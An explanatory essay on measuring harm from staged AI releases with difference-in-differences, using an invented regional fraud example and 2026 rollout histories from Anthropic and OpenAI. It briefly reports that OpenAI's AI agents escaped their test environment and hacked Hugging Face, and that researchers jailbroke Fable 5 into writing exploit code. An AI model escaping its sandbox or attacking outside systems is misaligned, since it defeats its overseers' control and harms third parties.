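# Estimating the effect of staged AI releases on harm when adopters choose their own timing

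## What a staggered rollout can reveal

A staggered rollout brings a policy or product to different places, customers or organisations on different dates. For example, most American states have expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, but in different years, and some have not expanded it. AI developers stagger a release when they open a product to some users, countries or uses before others. Researchers can use what happens in the places still waiting as evidence about what would have happened elsewhere without the policy or product.

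The usual method for analyzing that evidence is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in outcomes among those still waiting from the change among those who have adopted. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace it to the physicians Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and John Snow in 1855, and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences today. Researchers have begun to use it on AI products too. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), for example, applies it to open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times. Whether it can also measure the harm from a staged AI release, such as extra fraud or injuries, depends above all on what determined the adoption dates.

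### An invented example

Suppose a developer releases an AI assistant in stages in a country with twelve regions. Four regions get access at the start of July, four at the start of October, and four have no access all year. For each region, the analyst calculates how many fraud cases residents report per month per 100,000 residents. The example and all its numbers are invented.

Each region is a *unit*, the thing that gains access to the assistant. Its *adoption date* is the first month in which it has the assistant, and all regions with the same adoption date form a *cohort*. The fraud figure is a *harm rate*, which is the number of harmful events over a stated period divided by a stated measure of exposure (here, residents).

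Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, treat the adoption date as the cause under study, so each region has one possible outcome for each possible adoption date. Y_it(g) is the fraud rate in region i in month t if the region adopts at date g, and Y_it(∞) is the rate if it never adopts. With months numbered from January, a region that adopts in July has a September rate of Y_i9(7), which we can calculate from the fraud reports. Its *untreated outcome* for September, Y_i9(∞), is the rate it would have had if the assistant had never arrived, which we can never observe.

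The effect of the release on a July region in September is Y_i9(7) − Y_i9(∞). The average of this difference over the whole July cohort is the *effect on adopters*, which the technical literature calls the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT. In the notation of Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, where G_i is the date on which region i in fact adopted and E stands for an average:

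ATT(7, 9) = E[ Y_i9(7) − Y_i9(∞) | G_i = 7 ]

The first term is in the data. The whole difficulty lies in finding a believable stand-in for the second.

### Four numbers

In September, the July cohort has the assistant and the other eight regions do not. Average fraud rates, weighted equally by region, are as follows.

| | June | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July cohort (4 regions) | 30 | 41 | +11 |
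| Regions still waiting (8 regions) | 44 | 50 | +6 |
| Gap between them | −14 | −9 | +5 |

A before-and-after comparison uses only the top row. Fraud rose from 30 to 41 cases per 100,000, so the assistant seems to have added 11. This puts the June figure in place of the missing September one, which assumes that nothing else would have changed the fraud rate over the summer. That is hard to believe, since in the second row, where nobody had the assistant, fraud rose by 6.

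Comparing adopters with non-adopters in September gives a different and misleading answer. The July cohort had 41 cases and the waiting regions had 50, which would suggest that the assistant prevented 9, but the July cohort already had 14 fewer cases in June, before anyone had access. *ECON 730*, a lecture course on causal inference (Sant'Anna, 2026), splits such a comparison into the effect on adopters plus selection bias, the gap that would have existed between the groups even without adoption. In the course's invented example, a training scheme raises trainees' wages by 4.5, yet they still earn 5.5 less than untrained workers because the workers who signed up were those on low wages.

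Difference-in-differences uses all four numbers. It starts from the July cohort's own June rate and adds the change that the waiting regions went through:

estimated untreated outcome = 30 + (50 − 44) = 36

estimated effect on adopters = 41 − 36 = 5

Subtracting one change from the other, 11 − 6, also gives 5. By this estimate, the release added 5 fraud cases per 100,000 residents in September. That is less than half the before-and-after estimate, and it has the opposite sign to the estimate from comparing regions.

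Real data can produce errors just as large. Baker and colleagues run the calculation on deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64 in US counties. In states that expanded Medicaid in 2014, the average county rate rose from 419.2 in 2013 to 428.5 in 2014. In states that had not expanded it by 2019, the rate rose from 474.0 to 483.1 over the same period. A before-and-after analyst would conclude that the expansion caused about 9 extra deaths per 100,000, while an analyst who compared the two groups in 2014 would conclude that it prevented about 55. The difference-in-differences estimate is an increase of 0.1, with a standard error (a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance) of 3.7, so there is no detectable effect.

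That estimate counts every county equally. When Baker and colleagues weight counties by population instead, it becomes a fall of 2.6 deaths, with a standard error of 1.5. They offer both figures as a teaching exercise, not as their best estimate of what Medicaid did, but the gap matters because the first figure is an average over counties and the second is an average over people. An analyst of the AI assistant faces the same choice of weights if one July region holds most of the cohort's residents.

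### What has to be true

Attributing the difference, 11 − 6 = 5, to the release requires three assumptions. *Parallel trends* means that, without the release, average fraud would have changed by the same amount in the July cohort as in the waiting regions. *No anticipation* means that a coming release does not affect fraud in a region before that region gets access. *No spillover* means that access in one region does not affect fraud in another.

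Parallel trends is weaker than it may sound. The two groups can have very different amounts of fraud, as they do here, provided the difference would have stayed put. Roth and colleagues give a simple model in which the assumption holds:

Y_it(∞) = α_i + φ_t + ε_it

Here α_i is a fixed level for each region, φ_t is a shift that all regions share in month t, and ε_it is whatever remains. A developer can favour regions with a low α_i without biasing the estimate. But the estimate is biased if adoption is correlated with ε_it, because ε_it is what makes fraud in one region diverge from fraud in another.

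The assumption concerns the July cohort's untreated outcome in September. Nobody observes that outcome, so Zeldow and Hatfield (2021) call the assumption untestable in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference-in-differences studies*. Analysts can gather evidence for or against the assumption, but no amount of data can settle whether it holds.

The assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. Fraud in the waiting regions rose by 6 cases, or nearly 14 percent. If the July cohort would have seen the same *percentage* rise without the release, its rate would have reached about 34 rather than 36, and the release would have added about 7 cases rather than 5. Trends that are parallel in cases are generally not parallel in percentages when the groups start from different levels. An analyst therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale, ideally a reason that predates the results.

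Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that the textbook formula for no anticipation only rules out an effect of the future on the past, which no sensible causal model allows anyway. Researchers actually worry that people will respond to a planned change before it happens. For example, insurers in Pennsylvania appear to have changed their premiums before the federal government approved the state's Medicaid expansion. In the invented country, suppose banks in the July regions hear of the release in May and tighten their checks, so that June fraud is 30 when it would otherwise have been 32. The calculation then starts from too low a base. The untreated September rate would have been 38, so the announcement and release together added 3 cases, not the 5 that the calculation gives. Baker and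 colleagues' remedy is to date the start of treatment from the announcement whenever the announcement itself changes outcomes.

Spillover biases the estimate by affecting the comparison group. If swindlers in a July region use the assistant on victims in a waiting region, the release caused some of the 50 cases in the waiting regions, and subtracting those cases understates the harm.

### Why a chosen date invites confounding

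Confounding ordinarily means that a cause's effect is mixed with the influence of something else associated with both the cause and the outcome. Difference-in-differences removes some of it automatically. Zeldow and Hatfield show that a characteristic that differs between adopters and the rest confounds this design only if it is related to the trend in the outcome, not just its level.

Suppose 60 percent of residents bank online in the July cohort and 40 percent in the waiting regions. If online banking adds the same amount of fraud every month, subtracting the June figures from the September figures removes its effect. But suppose scammers get better at exploiting online banking over the summer, so that each percentage point of it goes with 0.2 fraud cases in June and 0.3 in September. Even without the assistant, fraud would then have risen by 2 more cases in the July cohort than in the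 waiting regions (20 points times 0.1), so the release would be responsible for 3 of the estimated 5 extra cases. This kind of confounder is easy to miss because the share of residents banking online never changed in either group.

If the developer had drawn the dates by lot, any such difference would be due to chance and would tend to shrink as the number of regions grew. Athey and Imbens use random dates as their benchmark and note that whoever runs a rollout can guarantee them by design. Design can't guarantee that people won't anticipate the rollout, because that depends on how they behave. But developers and governments rarely have a reason to draw lots. States decided on Medicaid expansion largely for economic and political reasons, and the result was uneven across regions. Only 4 of the 22 states that expanded in 2014 are in the South, compared with 7 of the 10 that have not expanded.

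A freely chosen release date is worse for the estimate than an arbitrary one because the chooser usually knows something about the outcome. Suppose the developer's staff expect fraud to climb in certain regions this summer and make those regions wait. Fraud there climbs by 6. In the July cohort, which the developer picked because it expected fraud to stay steadier there, fraud would have climbed by only 2 without the release, reaching 32 in September. The release therefore added 9 cases, but the calculation still returns 5, so the developer's caution makes the release look safer than it was.

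In the extreme case, whoever chooses the release date knows each region's untreated outcomes before and after that date and acts on them. Baker and colleagues report that parallel trends can then hold only if every change in untreated outcomes is common to all regions. No developer has that much foresight, but most have some, and how much it undermines parallel trends depends on whether they acted on past, present or expected harm.

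### Those who have it and those who do not

Even a perfect estimate of the effect on adopters measures only what the release did in the July regions. A developer deciding whether to open the remaining regions needs to know what the release would do there, and that effect can differ considerably. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) estimates the pay premium for remote work from job postings on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. The premium was 0.14 log points (about 15 percent) for jobs that were remote, but would have been 0.21 (about 23 percent) for jobs that were not, because it was largest in industries where remote jobs were rare.

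The order of a rollout can produce the same kind of gap. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied an Opower programme that mails households a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. Utilities had tested it in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Predictions from the first ten sites overstated the average energy saving at the next 101 by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Press reports at the time put the savings at around 2 percent. Because each trial was randomised, confounding within the sites cannot explain the overstatement. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut.

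When the effect is harmful, the same mechanism can instead make early results understate the harm to later adopters. If the July regions came first because their banks have good fraud controls, the remaining regions may see well over the 5 extra cases found there.

*Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (Forastiere, Li and Baccini, 2024) distinguishes evaluation, which estimates an intervention's effect on the units and in the period studied, from prediction, which estimates its effect in a later period. Prediction requires extra assumptions about how the conditions that shape the effect will change, and past data cannot supply those assumptions. In the invented country, these conditions include the assistant itself, which its developer may update several times before the last region gets it.

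### The order of the work

An analyst of a staged release first chooses which harm to count and what exposure to divide it by, since every later number depends on that choice. The analyst then records who set the release order and what they knew at the time, preferably before anyone has seen results that could bias the account. Next, the analyst makes two estimates. The first compares early recipients with those still waiting, using methods designed for many adoption dates if there are more than two groups. The second uses each region's earlier records to forecast its harm without the release. The analyst uses the estimates and the record of the release order to judge whether the timing depended on the harm, whether harm spread between regions, and how long any region was actually still waiting. Finally, the analyst tests the assumptions as far as the data allow and quantifies how wrong the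 estimate could be.

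## Choosing the harm to count and the exposure to divide it by

The fraud rates in the invented country include every case that residents reported, whatever tool the swindler used. If an analyst instead counted only the frauds that investigators trace to the assistant, reasoning that those are the ones the release could have caused, the comparison group would contribute nothing to the estimate. Nobody can trace a fraud to a product that isn't out yet, so this count is zero everywhere before July and stays at zero in every waiting region. If the July cohort has 8 traced cases per 100,000 residents in September, difference-in-differences gives (8 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 8, which is just the cohort's raw rate.

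That count can differ greatly from the effect of the release. Some of the 8 victims might have lost their money anyway, to a phone scam or a swindler using a different chatbot. Investigators will also miss frauds in which the assistant's role was hidden, and they can't count the frauds it prevented by warning someone. Total reported fraud reflects all of these. If the total rose by 5 because of the release while investigators traced 8 cases to it, then 3 of the 8 may have replaced other frauds. A before-and-after design therefore needs the total harm of one kind in a defined population, recorded in the same way throughout.

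### Per resident or per use

The analyst must also say whose harm to count and what to divide it by. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template with four blanks: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. In its worked example, the exposure is a conversation in which an American user seeks a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a response that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

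Mengesha and colleagues estimate that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, but the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. Both estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's figures, because the researchers applied the company's estimate of how many users have such conversations, and its grading of its own models' replies, to every chatbot. So the fall in harm per conversation mostly reflects the improvement OpenAI measured in its own products.

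To measure what a release did to a region, researchers should divide harm by something the release cannot change, such as the number of residents. Dividing by conversations answers a different question, which is whether chatbots have become safer to use. Suppose that residents of the July cohort would have made 10 online payments each in September without the assistant, and make 15 with it. Fraud per 100,000 residents rises from 36 to 41, while fraud per million payments falls from 36 to about 27. Both figures are correct, but dividing by payments hides any harm that the release causes by getting people to pay online more often. Dividing by uses of the assistant is even worse, because there were none before the release.

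### Three quantities in one count

Public databases of AI incidents are the most obvious place to look for data, and they record neither total harm nor exposure. A raw count from one of them is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = harm per unit of exposure × amount of exposure × chance that an incident is recorded

The count can therefore rise because a product has become more dangerous, more people use it, or journalists have become more interested. In the chatbot example, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection that draws mainly on news reports, rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Matching entries in a similar OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD entries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

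Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to separate the three quantities with methods that health agencies use on patchy disease reports. Their main case was driverless cars, because California requires companies that test them to report both collisions and miles driven. From the AI Incident Database they took 75 incidents, covered by 565 reports, between July 2014 and February 2025. Mileage data were available from December 2020 to November 2024, when the database held 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles:

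39 ÷ 23.4 = 1.67 incidents per million miles

The monthly rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles per month, with a p-value of 0.274. If the true rate were constant, chance would produce a trend at least that steep about 27 percent of the time. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects growing deployment rather than growing danger. They may be right, but the data are also compatible with a constant or slowly rising rate.

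The 1.67 is also hard to interpret, as they partly acknowledge. The miles were all driven in California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere. Nor are all 75 incidents collisions, since they include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The figure is best read as the number of newsworthy events, of several kinds and in several places, per million miles of testing in California.

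California's mandatory reports of driverless-car collisions allowed a direct check on the incident database. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to 0.20 at best, which was not statistically significant. The database was therefore almost no help in showing when these collisions became more or less common, and there is little reason to trust it more for fraud.

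### Late reports

In the driverless-car data, the mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay curve with a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. An analyst who sorts incidents by report date can easily count an incident that happened before a release as one that happened afterward.

Sorting by the date of the event solves that problem, but the latest months are then always incomplete. Suppose the analyst in the invented country does the calculation in early October, when the records contain 90 percent of June's fraud cases but only 60 percent of September's.

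| | June, as recorded | September, as recorded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July cohort | 27.0 | 24.6 | −2.4 |
| Regions still waiting | 39.6 | 30.0 | −9.6 |

The estimated effect is now 7.2 cases rather than 5, even though delays were identical in both groups. The waiting regions had more fraud to begin with, so they lost more cases to the missing reports. One remedy is to count only cases reported within a fixed time of the event, say 90 days, for every month in the data, and to wait until 90 days after the last month ends. Another is to scale up recent months using past delays, as Abraham and colleagues do. In their second case study, on deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people), they multiplied the newest month's count by as much as five.

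### When publicity looks like harm

A release can also change how much harm gets reported. Suppose the assistant has no effect on fraud. In September the July cohort suffers 90 frauds per 100,000 residents, and victims would normally report 40 percent of them, or 36. But when the assistant arrives, local newspapers run stories about AI scams, more victims realise what has happened to them, and the share reported rises to just under 46 percent, or 41 frauds. The difference-in-differences estimate is then 5 extra frauds per 100,000, so the change in reporting alone would produce the whole of the original estimate.

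The effect of national coverage on reporting would not necessarily cancel out. If the same stories raised reporting by the same proportion in the waiting regions, their September rate would be 57 instead of 50, and the estimate would become −2, so the release would seem to have prevented fraud. An equal proportional rise cancels out only if the analyst compares percentage changes.

Something like this happened in France in 2017, when a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox went on sale amid heavy media coverage. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, French patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects of medicines that year, 42 percent of all those collected, and most of their reports concerned the new formula. Researchers looked for a pharmacological explanation and found none. Publicity is therefore a plausible cause of much of the surge, though patients may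 still have been harmed. The evidence for AI is weaker. Abraham and colleagues found that when searches for "deepfake" were one standard deviation higher, recorded deepfake incidents were 88 percent higher, but the p-value was 0.121.

Media records can even move in the opposite direction to harm. In October 2023 the driverless-taxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the mandatory records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the AI Incident Database has slightly more driverless-car incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before.

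*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, warns that incidents may attract less press coverage as AI becomes routine. If so, incidents in the later cohorts of a staged release are less likely to be reported than those in the first, and the product will appear to grow safer with each stage even if the rate of harm stays the same. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A developer that releases its product in English-speaking countries first may see more recorded incidents there for that reason alone.

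Some harms hardly appear in the databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that dependency on a chatbot builds up slowly and rarely produces a single event to report.

The best outcomes to count are those recorded in the same way whether or not anyone is interested in AI, such as deaths, hospital admissions or answers to a victim survey that asks the same questions every year. Complaints alone can miss a great deal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the 16.6 billion dollars of losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024 with an estimate of 500 billion dollars a year for cybercrime worldwide. The two figures cover different places and costs, so the gap isn't all under-reporting, but the paper treats the FBI total as a lower bound.

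### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reporting could remove the dependence on the press. California's rules for testing driverless cars come close to what an analyst needs. Companies must report each collision within ten days and their autonomous miles every year, or face penalties.

The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so its data lack a denominator for calculating crash rates. NHTSA warns that its crash totals are not adjusted for either. IIHS, an American road-safety institute, has asked it to start collecting mileage. A Federal Register notice from May 2026 ends the duty to file a monthly report when there have been no crashes, so outsiders can no longer tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or failed to report them.

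The duties are narrower for general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must also alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the reportable events as catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. An analysis for the California State Assembly puts the catastrophic scale at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but California said the incident did not qualify under the law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover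 the first rogue AI hacks*).

Researchers can't see the individual incident reports. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that public-records laws do not apply to them and that the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier-AI laws that New York and Illinois have since enacted, which also include incident reporting. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor ordered new safety rules in September 2026, so California's duties may widen.

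The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring reports of serious incidents involving both the most capable general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, a legal category defined by use. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them, and that the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

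None of these laws would produce a monthly count of ordinary fraud by region. An analyst of the invented release would have to get that count from banks, police or surveys, just as they would for fraud that didn't involve AI.

### Attempts, successes and losses

When no outcome data exist, as before a release, developers and regulators can estimate harm from its parts. For each route to harm, such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, Anterola and colleagues write:

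expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They then subtract the harm expected without AI and add up the differences across all routes. For ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, they assume 500,000 attempts a year without AI. They further assume that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 10 percent to that number if anyone could use it through a public interface. With a 30 percent chance of success and a loss of 550,000 dollars each time, the extra harm is

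50,000 × 0.30 × $550,000 = $8.25 billion a year

The harm from ten such routes adds up to 67.9 billion dollars a year. To compare ways of releasing the model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm on each route by a multiplier for the release condition. The multiplier is 1 for public access, 2 for weights anyone can download, between 0.45 and 0.60 for public access with stronger safety filters, and between 0.001 and 0.09 for access limited to vetted customers. The annual total ranges from 0.32 billion dollars for vetted access to 135.8 billion for downloadable weights.

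These multipliers are the authors' guesses, as they acknowledge, and so are the attempt numbers and success rates. A staged release could replace some of the guesswork. If a developer moved some regions from vetted to public access while others waited, the change in total losses would be evidence about the multiplier. It would also be evidence about net harm, because actual losses already reflect whatever defenders did with the same model, whereas Anterola and colleagues set the defensive benefits of AI to zero in their main estimate.

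The formula also shows that a flat harm rate can hide an increase in attempts. If the assistant doubles the number of attempted frauds in a region while banks halve the success rate, total fraud stays the same. Counting attempts would reveal the increase, but most failed attempts go unreported.

### How much exposure a rare harm needs

Suppose a pilot release ends with no serious injuries. If each of n exposures carries an independent risk p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which is the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the risk. A pilot with no serious injuries in 100,000 user-months (one user-month is one person using the product for a month) therefore cannot rule out a rate of 30 per million user-months.

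A few trials without a success are weak evidence that the success rate is low. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, as below 5 percent on a simulated attack on a company network, because it failed in all ten trials. With ten failures in ten trials, the true rate could be as high as about 26 percent. Lowering that upper limit to 5 percent would take about 60 failures in a row.

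Detecting an *increase* takes more data again, because chance affects the comparison group as well. Let m be the number of events expected in the comparison group, and suppose that an equally large group with access has R times the comparison group's rate. If events occur independently, the square root of a count has a variance of about 1/4 however large the count is, so the difference between two square roots has a variance of about 1/2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level, the expected difference must be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for m gives

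m = 2.8² ÷ [2(√R − 1)²]

| Increase in the harm rate | Events expected in the comparison group | User-months per group, at one event per million |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 23 | 23 million |
| 50 percent | 78 | 78 million |
| 10 percent | about 1,650 | 1.65 billion |

These figures are minimums. Difference-in-differences also subtracts two earlier counts, which vary by chance too, so the requirement doubles if the earlier period is as long as the later one. Clustered events raise it further. In Abraham and colleagues' deepfake data, the variation was 1.85 times what independent events would produce, which would raise the 23 to about 42.

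Ordinary fraud is common enough for chance to be a small problem. Detecting a rise from 36 to 41 cases per 100,000 in a simple comparison takes about 870 expected cases, or one month of data from a group of 2.4 million residents. But the broad count that made a before-and-after comparison possible can also hide a small effect. Suppose only 1 of the 36 cases involves AI of any kind and the release raises that to 2. Total fraud rises by less than 3 percent, and detecting the rise takes some 57 million resident-months in each group. Counting AI-assisted fraud directly would take only 2.3 million, but the count would then depend on how often victims and police recognise AI, and publicity around a release is likely to change that. A category such as impersonation fraud may be a workable compromise. It existed before the assistant did, nobody has to decide whether AI was involved, and the assistant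 would probably affect it more than fraud as a whole.

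## Recording who set the release order and why

After choosing which harm to count, the analyst needs to trace the two decisions that set an AI product's release dates. The first is when the product is ready for anyone outside the company. This usually depends on tests of the product, and it moves every customer's date together. The second is who gets the product first. This depends on facts about the customers, so early recipients may differ from those still waiting.

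In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, over nine months. It published a smaller version first and the full one last, and looked for problems between releases. Selected partners in AI and security research got the larger versions months early, but everyone else got each version at the same time, so no part of the public could serve as a comparison for the rest. OpenAI published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and could not take them back once people had downloaded them.

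Developers of the most capable American models now usually keep the weights private and let customers use the models over the internet. This lets developers choose which customers get access, change a model after release and switch it off. In 2026 they did all three, sometimes because the US government asked or ordered them to.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their first customers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations but did not release it to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the aim was to give defenders a head start, and lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is unusually clear about what they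 had in common, which is that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic released first to organisations with a great deal to lose. The cautious developer in the invented country did the reverse and made the regions with the worst fraud forecasts wait. Both orders depend on expected harm, so an analyst who knows only that a release was "cautious" can't tell whether the early group had higher or lower expected harm than the rest.

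Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so an organisation that already had good security could presumably start sooner than one that had to improve it. An analyst who used the announcement date, 2 June, as the access date for all of them would count some as users before they had the model, and would miss a possible link between early access and good security.

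In the same post, Anthropic said it couldn't yet offer such capabilities to everyone because no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a few Glasswing partners. Because a reason for waiting can lapse within a week, the analyst should record the date of each one.

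Later Mythos models have gone to organisations that apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes programmes in which security teams and life scientists request access and the company vets them. The release order then depends partly on who applied and when, and an organisation may well apply because it has just been attacked.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra under its own written rule, the Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards for a model with "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. In early August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had such capabilities and slowed its development. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave another reason, the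 break-in at Hugging Face by the company's AI agents, though Astra was not involved. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra reached the critical level and that new safeguards made it safe enough to release. Release began two days later. Organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access came first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that this order was chosen because businesses needed time to fix vulnerabilities. Access for the most advanced cybersecurity work had a separate queue, which began with a small group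 of testers.

A written threshold helps the analyst because it shows what the company, before seeing the test results, had promised to do. But thresholds differ between companies and change over time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, and that Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend partly on market pressures. Competitors' launches and commercial deadlines therefore belong in the record beside the stated safety reasons.

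### When a government sets the date

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers on 26 June 2026, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that it limited the group at the government's request. The request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who said the offices intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests had put the model below the company's critical threshold, but its announcement also justified a phased release on the grounds that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. Because OpenAI gave both this reason and the government's request, an outsider can't tell how it would have staged the release without the request.

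Outsiders also cannot identify the first cohort. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts it at around 20 organisations and notes that OpenAI did not disclose their names or types. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback. They also report critics' complaint that such a system has no published criteria or appeal process. The public record does not show whether the government favoured organisations with strong security or likely targets of attack. If it favoured those with strong security, the early group would have had fewer incidents than most customers even without the model, whereas if it favoured likely targets, the group would have had more.

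Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, citing Axios, that the White House cleared the model after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. General release began on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026), so the vetted customers had exclusive access for at most 13 days. Twenty organisations using the model for 13 days would total 260 organisation-days, which is very little for detecting a rare harm.

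On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the government barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department did this through export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, which left no comparison between nationalities. The interruption to existing customers' access might still serve as a natural experiment, because the order did not respond to how much harm particular customers were experiencing.

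The reason for the order is harder to establish than its date. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which opposed the order, so an analyst would want the government's version as well.

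The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a classifier that Anthropic had added, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and had to use credits after that. An analyst who coded this history as "on, off, on" would miss changes in the safeguards, the sales channels and the price.

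Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the interruption, so customers who lost Fable 5 could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing harm before and during the interruption would at best measure what Fable 5 added to the risk from older models.

News reports are too imprecise for dating these events. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put two weeks between the order and the restoration, but Anthropic's dates are 19 days apart. Roytburg and Nolan placed the order in early June, and Holmberg attributed it to the White House. The differences in dates hardly matter with monthly fraud data, but they could spoil a weekly analysis of an interruption that lasted less than three weeks.

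### Models that never reach the public

A developer's information sometimes comes from internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

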